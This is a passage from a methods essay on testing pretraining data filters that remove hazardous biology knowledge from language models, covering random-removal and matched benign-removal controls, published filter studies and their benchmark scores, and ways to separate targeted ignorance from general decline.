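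Groups should describe the form of the text, not its subject. A developer who removes tokens only from harmless biology papers has built a matched benign-removal control rather than a random-removal one.

### Random spans for token-level filters

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens in a document. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. Removal also ignores those predictions, and it replaces the tokens in the input with a placeholder.

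Removing tokens from within a document damages the text that remains. If placeholders replace "insert the catheter" in "The nurse will insert the catheter before surgery", the model has to predict "before" from very little context. Thousands of such gaps might make the model worse at reading in general, which would lower its medical scores along with the rest. Deleting whole documents at random leaves every remaining sentence intact, so it can't test for this.

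The right control hides random spans of the same lengths as the filter's. The developer can record where each document's hidden spans begin and how long they are, then apply that pattern to another randomly chosen document of about the same length. The developer hides the new spans by the same method as the filter.

The span lengths need to match because the damage depends on the number of gaps as well as the number of tokens. Hiding 120 tokens as twelve spans of ten breaks the text in twelve places, whereas hiding 120 scattered single tokens breaks it in up to 120. Rathi and Radford first marked clearly medical tokens and then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical meaning, so their labels come in spans that can cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter".

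Copying whole patterns also preserves how unevenly the filter hides tokens across documents. Rathi and Radford found that about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Scattering the same number of spans evenly would put gaps in almost every document and leave few with large gaps.

Loss masking keeps the context whole, so a control that masks random spans mainly measures the effect of learning from fewer tokens. A control that removes random spans also measures the effect of broken context. If the developer uses the same random spans for both controls, the difference between their scores estimates that second effect.

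### Precedents in data attribution

Data attribution researchers trace a model's output back to particular training examples. They often check their claims by deleting examples and training the model again.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, predicted how a model's loss on one test item would change if a given training example were missing. Their method uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained model, so it needs no retraining. To check it, they took an image of a handwritten digit that a simple classifier had got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. They then retrained the classifier without each of these images in turn, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. The check did not include random removals.

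Later methods also train on random subsets of the data, though mostly to make or test predictions. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, datamodels, which trains many models on random subsets and uses the results to score each training example's effect on a particular output. The scores predict well, but accurate ones may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. *TRAK* introduces a method that needs less computation and tests it on random subsets. The method predicts the output of a model trained on each subset by adding up the scores of the subset's examples. The test measures the rank correlation between these predictions and the outputs of models actually trained on the subsets, and 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate it.

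*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of image generators, uses random removal as a control. The researchers removed the 1,000 training images that an attribution method ranked as most influential, retrained the generator and measured how much its images differed from those generated before the removal. Their "Random" baseline removed 1,000 training images at random, which shows how much the output changes when any 1,000 images are removed. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the median pixel distance was 15.07 after removing the images chosen by the researchers' own method and 11.02 after removing those chosen by TRAK, another attribution method.

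Counting examples is enough when every image in a dataset has the same number of pixels. Text documents vary in length, so counting documents would repeat the error described earlier.

Rathi and Radford suggest that future filters could select text by its estimated influence on a capability instead of by its subject. Such a filter may delete text that looks unrelated to the hazard, so it would be hard to judge the filter by reading what it removed. Random removal would be a more important control for this kind of filter than for one that deletes papers on viruses.

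### Precedents in linguistics

Linguists have run experiments much closer to hazard filtering, deleting a grammatical pattern from the training text and testing whether the model still learns it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which they call AANNs (article, adjective, numeral, noun). They found 2,448 in a corpus of about 100 million words, or one in roughly 4,700 utterances. They tested how often their 97-million-parameter models rated a correct phrase higher than all four of its corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the detected AANNs still scored 47%.

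Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models had learned the pattern partly from more common related constructions, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". They also deleted these constructions, one type at a time, and measured the probability the models assigned to correct AANNs. The largest deletion removed 571,874 cases in which an adjective followed "a", "an" or "another".

A model might do worse after such a deletion simply because it lost so much text. The random-removal control therefore lost as many tokens as the largest deletion removed, but they were chosen at random and the patterns under study were protected. As in all the experiments, other text from the corpus was then added so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The control tests whether losing that much varied text does harm even when the total stays the same.

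The control models did almost as well as models whose training data had lost only the AANNs, and better than models whose data had also lost the important related phrases. For instance, deleting phrases that treat an amount as singular made unseen AANNs 36.5% less probable on average. The amount of text removed can't explain that drop, because the control lost at least as much text as any of the targeted deletions. This also meant that a single control could serve as the comparison for all of them.

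Misra and Mahowald's random-removal control has two weaknesses. They write that they matched tokens, but they list the same figure, 571,874, for the largest deletion and the random one, and for the largest deletion it counts cases. If they matched the number of utterances instead, the control probably lost fewer tokens, because utterances with an article and an adjective tend to be longer than average. Also, their three training runs per corpus used different random starting values but the same deletion, so the runs don't show how much the result depends on which utterances were removed.

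Even so, few hazard-filter studies would have the computing time for as many runs. The project trained 114 models, each for about 21 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 2,400 hours in total.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a related method, filtered corpus training, with fifteen filters that each delete every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern. The original corpus had 3.05 million sentences. After filtering, the researchers randomly cut the fifteen filtered corpora and the unfiltered one to 2.4 million lines each. The reduced unfiltered corpus is a random-removal control, and because all the corpora are the same size, it works as the control for all fifteen filters. A developer who wants to compare several filter settings could copy this design, but would have to discard text at random in every run except the one with the strictest filter.

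The researchers again matched the number of lines rather than tokens. Longer sentences are more likely to contain any given pattern, so the filters probably deleted longer sentences than average, which would leave the filtered corpora with fewer tokens than the control. The researchers compared each filtered model with the average of all models of the same architecture trained on the reduced full corpus, which reduces random variation in the baseline.

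### Hazard-filter studies

A search of preprints found no 2025 or 2026 study of filters for hazardous content that included a random-removal control, although one may exist elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues mainly compare an unfiltered baseline with models trained on data that went through stronger or weaker filters.

Rathi and Radford came closest to running this control, in two experiments with other purposes. In one, they compared several classifiers, setting each to flag exactly 20% of the tokens, so the differences between the resulting models came from which tokens each classifier chose. Better classifiers made better filters. A classifier that flagged 20% of the tokens at random would have been a random-removal control, except for the lengths of the removed spans.

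In the other experiment, they imitated a bad classifier by flipping a share of its labels at random, from medical to harmless and back. Filtering became much less effective with even a few more errors. But flipping labels also changes how much text the filter hides. If the original classifier flags 20% of the tokens and the researcher flips a tenth of all labels, 18% of the tokens are still correctly flagged and another 8% are newly flagged, for a total of 26%. When half the labels are flipped, the filter hides half of all tokens regardless of content. The result therefore combines the effects of choosing tokens less accurately and hiding more of them, so a random-removal control has to keep the amount fixed.

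An outside group can train the missing control only if it knows how many tokens the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, so others could count the removed tokens and train the control, which would take another run of 550 billion tokens.

### What random removal cannot rule out

If the filtered model scores well below several random-removal controls that handled the gap left by removed tokens in the same way, lost volume and luck can't explain the whole drop in its score. If the filter is token-level and the controls removed random spans, broken context can't explain the whole drop either.

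This control is easy for a filter to beat. Random removal leaves most of the hazardous text in the corpus, and a model may not need much of it to learn the subject. Glarou and Jaggi cite Shilov and colleagues (2025), who found that a filtered model's loss on the target subject falls quickly when even a few documents on it get past the filter. Removing 20% of tokens at random leaves about four fifths of the text on that subject, so the control will probably score close to the unfiltered model.

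The main weakness of random removal is that it can't show whether the filter also removed the surrounding subject. Suppose biology makes up 3% of a corpus, and a developer deletes all of it to keep the model from learning about bioweapons. The control loses the same number of tokens, but only about 3% of the biology. The filtered model drops to near chance on the hazard test while the control's score barely changes, so the filter looks almost as effective as possible, even though the filtered model can no longer help a student with cell division.

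A crude filter may do better against this control than a careful one, because it also removes harmless text from which the model could have worked out some answers. Misra and Mahowald's models learned the construction in "a beautiful five days" less well when related constructions were removed from their training data, while random removal had almost no such effect.

Filtering whole documents can remove a lot of harmless text. A classifier that Rathi and Radford ran on whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, but by their labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing tokens at random would mostly take out text on other subjects, so this control could not show how much of the filtered model's drop in performance on medical questions came from losing the non-medical half of the flagged documents.

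## Removing harmless text on the same topic

The matched benign-removal control tests whether a filter lowered the hazard score by removing harmless text on the same topic. The developer keeps the hazardous text, deletes as many tokens of harmless text on that topic as the filter removed, and trains a model on the rest. If this model scores as low as the filtered model, the loss of harmless text could explain both scores, and the filtered model's score is weak evidence that removing hazardous text had an effect.

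The hard part is choosing harmless text that resembles the hazardous text in everything except the hazard. There are three practical ways to find it.

### Text that the blocklist flagged and the classifier cleared

The documents that a two-stage filter's blocklist flags but its classifier clears are candidates for matched removal. The blocklist from O'Brien and colleagues has 6,178 terms, many of them ordinary laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" and "Taq DNA polymerase". A paper on gene activity in tomatoes could easily contain two of these terms, which is enough for the blocklist to flag it, and the classifier should then clear it. The paper shares its vocabulary and much of its background knowledge with hazardous papers, so it is the kind of text that should be removed from the control model's training data.

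There may not be enough harmless text on the same topic to remove. The classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous, and the filter removes documents above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used two thresholds, and the table shows what each left over in the last 50 billion tokens of training, the stage they call annealing.

| Classifier threshold | Removed (share of documents) | Flagged but cleared | Cleared documents per removed document |
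|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.02% | 7.34% | 3.6 |
| 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.40% | 0.9 |

At the lower threshold, there are about a tenth fewer cleared documents than the control needs. The shortfall in tokens is probably larger, because the cleared documents are likely to be shorter. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores too high, so long documents have more chances to be removed. A control for the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36%, would have less than half the documents it needs.

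When the cleared text runs out, the developer can also remove documents that contain only one listed term, and after that general biology. Each addition brings the token counts closer together but makes the control's removed text less related to the hazardous subject. Filtering out a smaller amount of hazardous text to make the amounts equal isn't a good alternative, since the model could learn the subject from what remains.

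The cleared text may also be off topic. O'Brien and colleagues sampled documents that their full filter, including the classifier, had removed from the annealing data. The sample included a news story on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Since the classifier marked pages like these as hazardous, the text it cleared probably contains many more. Removing them takes no microbiology out of the training data, which makes the control little more demanding than random removal.

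### Text just below the threshold

The developer can instead rank the surviving documents by the classifier's probability and remove them from the highest down until the number of tokens removed matches the filter's. If the classifier has scored the whole corpus, there will be enough documents to reach that number. The first documents removed will be those the classifier could barely tell from hazardous text.

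Some of the documents in a matched set taken from just below the threshold will be hazardous text that the filter missed. Documents scoring between the two thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5, made up 2.94% of the annealing data, more than the 2.02% that the higher threshold removed. A developer who filtered at 0.5 and took a matched set from just below that threshold would therefore draw all of it from text that the lower threshold would have removed.

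EleutherAI, which released the models, lists results for filters at both thresholds on its web page *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. With the threshold at 0.5 throughout training, the filtered model scored 29.4% on the stricter hazard test that hides the answer options (the cloze test). With the threshold at 0.0105, it scored 25.7%, about chance. On the multiple-choice test without the easily guessed questions (the robust test), the scores were 38.0% and 35.3%. These gaps are modest for tests of about a thousand questions, and each score comes from a single training run, but the model filtered at 0.0105 scored lower on both tests. Text scoring between the two thresholds therefore seems to have taught the model some answers.

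A control that removed the band just below the threshold would probably have scored lower too, and the developer couldn't tell whether the removed documents were missed hazards or harmless background. Leaving a gap below the threshold reduces this problem but makes the removed set less similar to the filtered text. The threshold of 0.0105 already reduces it considerably, because the classifier gives documents below it a probability of about 1% or less of being hazardous. That probability may not be accurate on web text, though. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the annealing data, and they did not measure the filter's error rate on the data they trained on.

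### Nearest neighbours

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a document, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer can use embeddings to match each document the filter removed with a similar harmless one.

1. They compute an embedding for every document in the corpus.
2. For each removed document, they list the surviving documents from the same source with about the same length and quality score.
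3. They pick the one with the closest embedding that no other document has taken.
4. They stop when the partners hold as many tokens as the removed documents. If the closest available partner is further away than a limit they set in advance, they record the gap instead of filling it with a poor match.

Choosing a similar partner for each removed document gives the closest match of the three methods, because each document is matched individually and the choice doesn't depend on the filter's own vocabulary or scores. This method is also the most likely to pick hazardous documents that the filter missed, since the document most similar to a hazardous paper may well be another hazardous paper. Partners run out in small specialised fields, where twenty removed papers may all have the same few close matches.

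This control can also mislead because WMDP, the hazard test, measures the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, much of which appears in harmless text. Suppose a filter removes a paper on making a virus more infectious, and the closest document it keeps is a review of the viral vectors used in gene therapy. WMDP has questions on viral vectors, so if the control is trained without thousands of such reviews, its hazard score may fall as far as the filtered model's, even though the filter kept those reviews. The developer would then wrongly attribute the drop caused by losing the reviews to the filter.

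A large fall in the control's score shows that the test depends on harmless text on the same topic, but not that the filter removed that text. To establish that, the developer has to check what the filter deleted. The most relevant documents to remove from the control's training data are the harmless ones that the filter deleted by mistake. If these contain too few tokens, their nearest neighbours are better choices for removal than the nearest neighbours of the hazardous documents.

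Backfill can also weaken the control. If the developer replaces the deleted documents with a fresh sample from the same pool, some of the new text will be on the same topic and will restore part of what was removed. Backfill for both the control model and the filtered model should come from the same set of documents outside the topic.

### Auditing the set

Whichever method the developer uses, people who know the subject need to read part of the chosen set before any training starts.

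1. The developer draws a few hundred documents, giving long documents a proportionally higher chance, because the control is matched on tokens.
2. They mix in documents that the filter removed and hide which is which. This shows how often the reviewers recognise a hazard when they see one.
3. Reviewers mark each document as hazardous, harmless and on the topic, or off the topic.
4. For each question in the hazard test, the developer searches the chosen set for passages that answer it, and flags the question if one turns up.
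5. They replace the groups of documents that fail and draw a new sample.

If reviewers find no hazardous documents in a sample of 300 from the text the control removes, the true share of hazardous documents in that text is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The share of the corpus's hazardous text that the control loses matters more. On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones. If it did as well on the training corpus, it would miss 2% of the hazardous text, and a control that removed all of that 2% would still keep the other 98%.

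Losing 2% of the hazardous text should hardly affect the control, because models learn a subject from small amounts of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found this in an experiment that filtered the Spanish out of children's stories in English and Spanish. Missed hazardous text is therefore a serious problem for the control mainly when the filter misses a lot of it. If the filter catches only 60%, a nearest-neighbour search could collect much of the remaining 40%.

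The developer should keep the flagged questions but score them separately. A drop in the control's score on them is then easy to explain, and the remaining questions give a cleaner comparison with the filtered model.

### Removing each kind of text, and both

The matched control is one of four models the developer can train by removing the hazardous text, the harmless text on the same topic, both, or neither.

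| | Neighbours kept | Neighbours removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text kept | Unfiltered model | Matched benign-removal control |
| Hazardous text removed | Precise filter | Broad filter |

A precise filter removes only hazardous text, and a broad filter removes the neighbours too. Real filters fall somewhere between the two.

The advantage of training all four is that the developer can measure the interaction, which is how far the effect of removing both kinds of text differs from the sum of their separate effects:

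interaction = (fall with both removed) − (fall with hazardous text removed) − (fall with neighbours removed)

Each fall is measured from the unfiltered model's hazard score. The table gives invented scores for three cases.

| Case | Unfiltered | Hazardous text removed | Neighbours removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 50% | 40% | 46% | 36% | 0 |
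| Either kind is enough | 50% | 48% | 48% | 32% | +14 |
| Both kinds are needed | 50% | 30% | 32% | 28% | −16 |

In the middle row, removing either kind of text lowers the score by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 18, because the model can learn the tested knowledge from either one. A developer who trained only the model with the precise filter would think the filter had failed because of poor classification, and might spend months improving the classifier without removing the knowledge. To remove it, they would also have to filter out the harmless text on the same topic and accept a model that is worse at harmless uses.

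The bottom row is what you would expect if a model needs the background to understand the hazardous papers, and needs both to answer the test questions. The chance level can also produce this pattern. If removing hazardous text lowers the score from 50% to 27%, and removing neighbours lowers it to 40%, these drops add up to 33 points. The score can only fall about 25 points before it reaches chance, so the interaction will be negative whatever the model has learned. Measuring the loss on the correct answers helps, because the loss can keep rising after accuracy has reached chance.

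An interaction is also noisier than the difference between two models, because it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ, compared with 1.4σ for the difference. If σ is one point, an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Lost volume matters less here than in a two-model comparison. If the developer shortens the filtered runs and the two sets hold *m* tokens each, the broad-filter model loses 2*m* tokens and the other two filtered models lose *m* each. If the effect of lost volume is roughly proportional to the number of tokens lost, it cancels out of the interaction. It doesn't cancel out of the separate falls, so the developer still needs equal token budgets to interpret those.

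### Strong and weak filters on a 6.9-billion-parameter model

The published study by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to this design. They trained all their models on 550 billion tokens, so volume is equal apart from the small amount of text repeated for the filtered models.

The annealing data was half web pages. Most of the rest was scientific papers (23%), instruction-following examples (17%) and Wikipedia (7%). The share of science was deliberately higher than usual, to raise the unfiltered model's hazard score and leave room for filtering to lower it.

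The strong filter used only the blocklist in both stages, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter differed only in annealing, where it also used the classifier and replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. If those replacements were not already in the annealing data, the share of flagged-but-cleared documents there rose from 4.4% to about 9.4%.

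They also trained models on data filtered with the two remaining combinations of these filters. The table includes these models and the one that used the 0.5 threshold in both stages. "Two-stage" means the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust test | Cloze test | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
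| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

The filters removed a larger share of the above-chance score on the cloze hazard test than on the robust one. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored 11.3 points above chance. The weak filter removed 84% of that and the strong filter removed all of it. On the robust test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance. The weak filter removed half of that and the strong filter removed 42%. The remaining points on the robust test may come from the model comparing the four options and ruling some out using general biology, which it can't do on the cloze test because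 it doesn't see the options.

General biology is the near domain, and its scores are harder to determine. O'Brien and colleagues chart MMLU biology and the 53 non-biology subjects as separate bars, without printing the values. They describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor, with no apparent net loss outside biology. The printed MMLU scores cover all 57 subjects, so they are almost useless for judging biology. If each subject counts equally, a 10-point fall in both high-school and college biology would lower the total by only 0.35 points. The weak filter's fall of 0.10 points is therefore compatible with a fair amount of damage to biology.

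The MMLU score is 1.71 points lower with the strong filter. For general biology alone to cause this drop, the score on each of the two biology subjects would have had to fall by about 49 points, so the drop must be spread over more subjects or be partly luck. Luck is hard to rule out because another table in the same paper gives the unfiltered model 45.70% on MMLU instead of 44.92%, and 51.87% instead of 47.08% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. If the scores in that table are the right comparison, the weak filter's apparent gain of 7 points on LAMBADA shrinks to about 2.

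### What the extra models add

O'Brien and colleagues trained models beyond the main three that give some evidence on the effect of removing harmless text on the same topic. Four of these models used the blocklist or the two-stage filter at 0.0105, and all four lost the documents the classifier judged hazardous. They differ in whether they also lost the flagged-but-cleared documents in pretraining, in annealing, in both or in neither. Averaged over the other stage, removing the cleared documents in pretraining changed the robust score by −1.3 points and the cloze score by +0.1. Removing them in annealing changed the robust score by +1.4 and the cloze score by −1.4. The changes go in different directions and each is about the size of the sampling error, so there is little evidence that the cleared documents mattered once the hazardous text was gone.

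The cloze scores were already at chance, so they could hardly have shown an effect. The robust scores could have fallen another 9 to 12 points but didn't.

Removing harmless text on the same topic from the annealing data seemed to reduce general ability slightly. MMLU scores fell by 1.6 points with the blocklist as the pretraining filter and by 0.75 points with the two-stage filter.

The filter with the 0.5 threshold removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, yet the cloze score fell by 7.0 points. The strong filter lowered the score by 11.9 points but removed about nine times as many pretraining documents. The weaker filter removed so little that it can't have removed much of the harmless text on the same topic, so its result supports the targeted explanation better than the strong filter's does.

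The unfiltered model learned most of the knowledge in question during the long pretraining stage. EleutherAI lists its cloze score as 36.06% before annealing and 36.34% after. A matched control that removed harmless text on the same topic only from the short, science-heavy annealing stage would take far less compute, but it would probably miss the effect the developer is looking for.

O'Brien and colleagues excluded 405 easily guessed questions from the robust test. The unfiltered model got 73% of these right, the weak-filter model 57% and the strong-filter model 49%. The two filtered models differ only in their annealing data, where the strong filter deleted harmless biology and the weak filter added some. They scored within a point of each other on the 868 robust questions. Harmless biology may help a model guess well from the options even when it doesn't know the answer, which is a good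 reason to use the robust questions when measuring what harmless text on the same topic contributes.

The weak-filter model might also score lower than the unfiltered model because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, both models were trained further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had been screened with the blocklist. Each gained about 2 points on the robust test, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

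The other explanation was that the filtered models had become worse at handling biology in general. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. A model that had lost its basic biology would struggle to read a technical abstract, so this is evidence against a severe loss of background knowledge. The small remaining gap could mean that the filtered models lost a little background knowledge, or that the unfiltered model combined the abstract with things it already knew.

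They also trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers, as someone trying to undo the filter would. After 10,000 steps, these models still scored below the unfiltered model on both hazard tests. This is the study's main practical result, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from removing hazardous text or from removing harmless text on the same topic. A model without the harmless background would also be slow to learn from specialised papers. Separating the two causes would require giving the same extra training to a matched control.

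### The missing model

The unfiltered model fills one cell of the two-by-two design. The model trained with the strong filter fills the broad-filter cell, and the model that used the two-stage filter throughout comes closest to filling the precise-filter cell. No model fills the fourth cell, the matched benign-removal control, which would keep the hazardous documents and remove the harmless ones on the same topic.

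The weak effect of the neighbours has two possible explanations. They may not help a model answer WMDP questions at all, or they may help only when the hazardous papers are also in the training data. If the second explanation is right, the missing model would score well below the unfiltered one, and part of the strong filter's success would come from removing the neighbours.

The two-stage model still needs this control, even though it kept the cleared documents and fell to chance on the cloze test, because the classifier also removed harmless text. The sample of removed text that O'Brien and colleagues published includes a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a short encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, and a text about drought monitoring with its French translation. They think the false-positive rate is probably high. So even the most precise of their models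 at this threshold lost an unknown amount of ordinary medical microbiology.

To build the missing model, researchers would run the same blocklist and classifier, then delete harmless biomedical documents instead of the ones the classifier removed. An outside group would first have to repeat the filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution.

### Biology on Wikipedia

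Shilov and colleagues' other experiment uses subject categories instead of keywords, and it measures damage to neighbouring subjects more directly. They mainly wanted to test a training method that confines knowledge of a subject to one part of the network, which the developer can then delete, and they compared this method with data filtering.

The experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Each article's topic was the one that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest out of 64. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens and stood in for the hazardous subject. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, and the reported losses are averages over three runs.

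Both filters raised the loss on held-out biology articles, and the strict filter raised it more. Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered model on culture, geography, and history and society, because filtering left more training steps for those subjects.

The weak-filter model did worse than the unfiltered model on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though its training data still contained all the articles on those subjects and it trained on them about 4% more, since 1/(1 − 0.037) = 1.038. The loss of biology articles must have outweighed the extra training. The strict filter deleted the articles on these subjects and, as expected, did much more damage to performance on them.

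A filter can make a model worse at chemistry without deleting any chemistry text, so a lower near-domain score doesn't prove that the filter was imprecise. Making the filter more precise won't remove all the damage.

The experiment also covers only three of the four combinations of keeping or removing the target text and its neighbours. The weak filter corresponds to removing only the target text, and the strict filter to removing both. The missing model would keep the biology articles and lose the other three subjects. Without it, the strict filter's extra effect on biology is hard to interpret, because each article had only one label. An article on how the liver breaks down drugs might be labelled medicine but consist largely of biology. The strict filter may have worked better because medical and chemical articles teach general facts that help with biology, or because they contained a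 lot of biology that the weak filter missed. Training the missing model would show how much of the labelled biology a model can learn without the neighbouring subjects.

For a fair match, the developer would also have to trim the three neighbouring subjects to the size of the biology set, or test them one at a time. The developer could also vary how much neighbouring text is removed by using nested sets, as Maiwald and colleagues did for viral proteins.

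Shilov and colleagues then measured how much training on a half-biology mixture each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The weak-filter model needed 85 million biology tokens and the strict-filter model 92 million. Also removing three neighbouring subjects made relearning only about 8% slower, so most of the resistance on this measure came from removing biology itself. Their models were too small for tests such as WMDP, and biology fills nearly 4% of an encyclopedia, a much larger share than weapons research has of the web. A rarer subject might depend more on its neighbours, because the model would have fewer documents to learn it from directly.

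## Telling targeted ignorance from general decline

A developer who has trained the unfiltered model, both controls and the filtered model has to interpret their scores together. The developer hopes to see targeted ignorance, where the filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge and little else. The alternative is general decline, where the filtered model has become worse at most things, including hazard questions.

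### Four models, three scores

The scores in this example are invented. The developer shortened the three runs that had text removed from their training data, so the random-removal control measures the effect of training on less text. Random guessing scores 25% on every test. The percentages in brackets are relative scores, the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy that each model keeps.

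| Model | Hazard score | Near-domain score | Far-domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50 (100%) | 60 (100%) | 55 (100%) |
| Random-removal control | 49.5 (98%) | 59.5 (99%) | 55 (100%) |
| Matched benign-removal control | 47 (88%) | 52 (77%) | 55 (100%) |
| Filtered | 30 (20%) | 58 (94%) | 55 (100%) |

The random-removal model scored half a point lower than the unfiltered model on the hazard test, so lost volume explains almost none of the filtered model's 20-point fall. Removing harmless text on the same topic lowered the score by 3 points. The filtered model kept only a fifth of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the hazard test, but nearly all of its score in biology and all of it in the far domain. On these numbers, the filter did what the developer wanted.

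Suppose the benign-removal control scores 32 on the hazard test, or 28% of the above-chance score, instead of 47. This model was trained on every hazardous document in the corpus, yet it does about as badly as the model trained on none of them, which scores 30. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the developer can't tell 32 from 30.

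In this case, the hazard test score reflects knowledge of the whole subject, perhaps because many of the questions cover facts that a model learns from ordinary textbooks and reviews, such as which enzyme copies RNA into DNA. The filtered model's score of 30 is therefore weak evidence that it lacks hazardous knowledge in particular.

The filtered model's near-domain score of 58 shows that it kept most of its general biology. But the hazard test may depend on specialised harmless knowledge that a general biology exam doesn't cover, and the filter may have deleted that knowledge. A model may also need both kinds of text to answer the questions, which the developer could check with the two-by-two design. Until it does, the developer can say that the filtered model does badly on the test, but not why.

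### Why the falls do not add up to causes

It is tempting to split the 20-point fall into parts by subtracting successive models:

50 − 30 = (50 − 49.5) + (49.5 − 47) + (47 − 30) = 0.5 + 2.5 + 17

The developer might then report that losing volume lowered the score by 0.5 points, losing background by 2.5 and losing hazardous text by 17. These drops always add up to the total drop, because the middle scores cancel. But they would show the effect of each cause only if each model had lost everything the previous one lost, plus one more thing.

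The last step, from the benign-removal control to the filtered model, breaks this rule because it removes the hazardous text and also restores the harmless text. The 17 points are therefore the drop from losing the hazardous text minus the drop from losing the harmless text. If the filter removed no harmless text, the hazardous text accounts for about 19.5 points, not 17.

With the changed score, the error is much larger. The sum becomes 0.5 + 17.5 + 2, which attributes only 2 points to the removal of hazardous text and most of the drop to the loss of documents that the filtered model actually read. If the control had scored 28, the last term would be −2, as though removing hazardous text had raised the hazard score.

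The random-removal control alone still gives a sound split of the fall into the effect of data volume and the effect of which text the filter chose. Only the step that uses the benign-removal control has no causal meaning.

### The crossed pattern

The benign-removal control gives better evidence when the developer compares two scores at once. In the original example, the filtered model lost more than the control on the hazard test (20 points versus 3) and less on biology, the near domain (2 points versus 8).

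General decline can't explain a filtered model scoring lower than a control on a hazard test but higher on a near-domain test such as a biology exam. If a single quantity such as overall quality drove both scores, the model with the lower hazard score would also have the lower biology score. The filtered model's two scores would not be enough on their own, because a model that is weaker all round might lose 20 points on a hard hazard test and only 2 on an easy biology exam if the hazard test is more sensitive. The control rules out this explanation because its biology score falls further than its hazard score. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. They infer that two abilities are separate when one patient has lost the first and kept the second, and another patient has the reverse.

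The pattern counts as evidence only if the gaps on the hazard test and on biology are both larger than chance would produce. With 1,000 questions per test, the 17-point hazard gap is about eight standard errors and the 6-point biology gap is about 2.7. With only 400 biology questions, the biology gap would be 1.7 standard errors and the pattern would be doubtful. In the changed example, the filtered model still scores lower than the control on the hazard test and higher on biology, but the hazard gap is only 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

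### Matching on general ability

In the example, every model had the same far-domain score. A more aggressive filter might leave the filtered model at 51 in the far domain and 30 on the hazard test. None of the other models would then be equally weak, so the developer would not know how much of the drop in the hazard score to expect from general weakness alone.

A capability-matched comparison separates targeted ignorance from general decline. The developer weakens an unfiltered model, by stopping its training early or building it smaller, until its far-domain score matches the filtered model's 51. Suppose this weaker model scores 43 on the hazard test. General decline is then associated with a fall of 7 points from the original unfiltered model's score, and the filtered model has fallen 13 points further.

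If the developer saved checkpoints of the unfiltered model during training, the comparison needs no new training run. They test each checkpoint, find the two whose far-domain scores lie on either side of the filtered model's, and interpolate between their hazard scores. However, a mid-run checkpoint is saved while the learning rate is still high, so a short run with its own schedule gives a cleaner comparison, and it still takes less compute than the original run. A smaller model and a briefly trained one may lose rare facts at different rates, so both are worth trying.

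The developer should match the filtered model to a comparison model using a measure the filter can't have affected. If they use an exam that includes biology and medicine, the filter's damage to those subjects lowers the filtered model's total score, and they choose a comparison model that is too weak. That model will probably have a lower hazard score than a properly matched one, which makes the filter look less effective than it is.

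Shilov and colleagues raise this problem about their own method, which deletes part of the network. In their experiment on English and Spanish stories, the method left a higher loss on English than filtering did, so a higher loss on Spanish could have simply meant that the whole model was worse.

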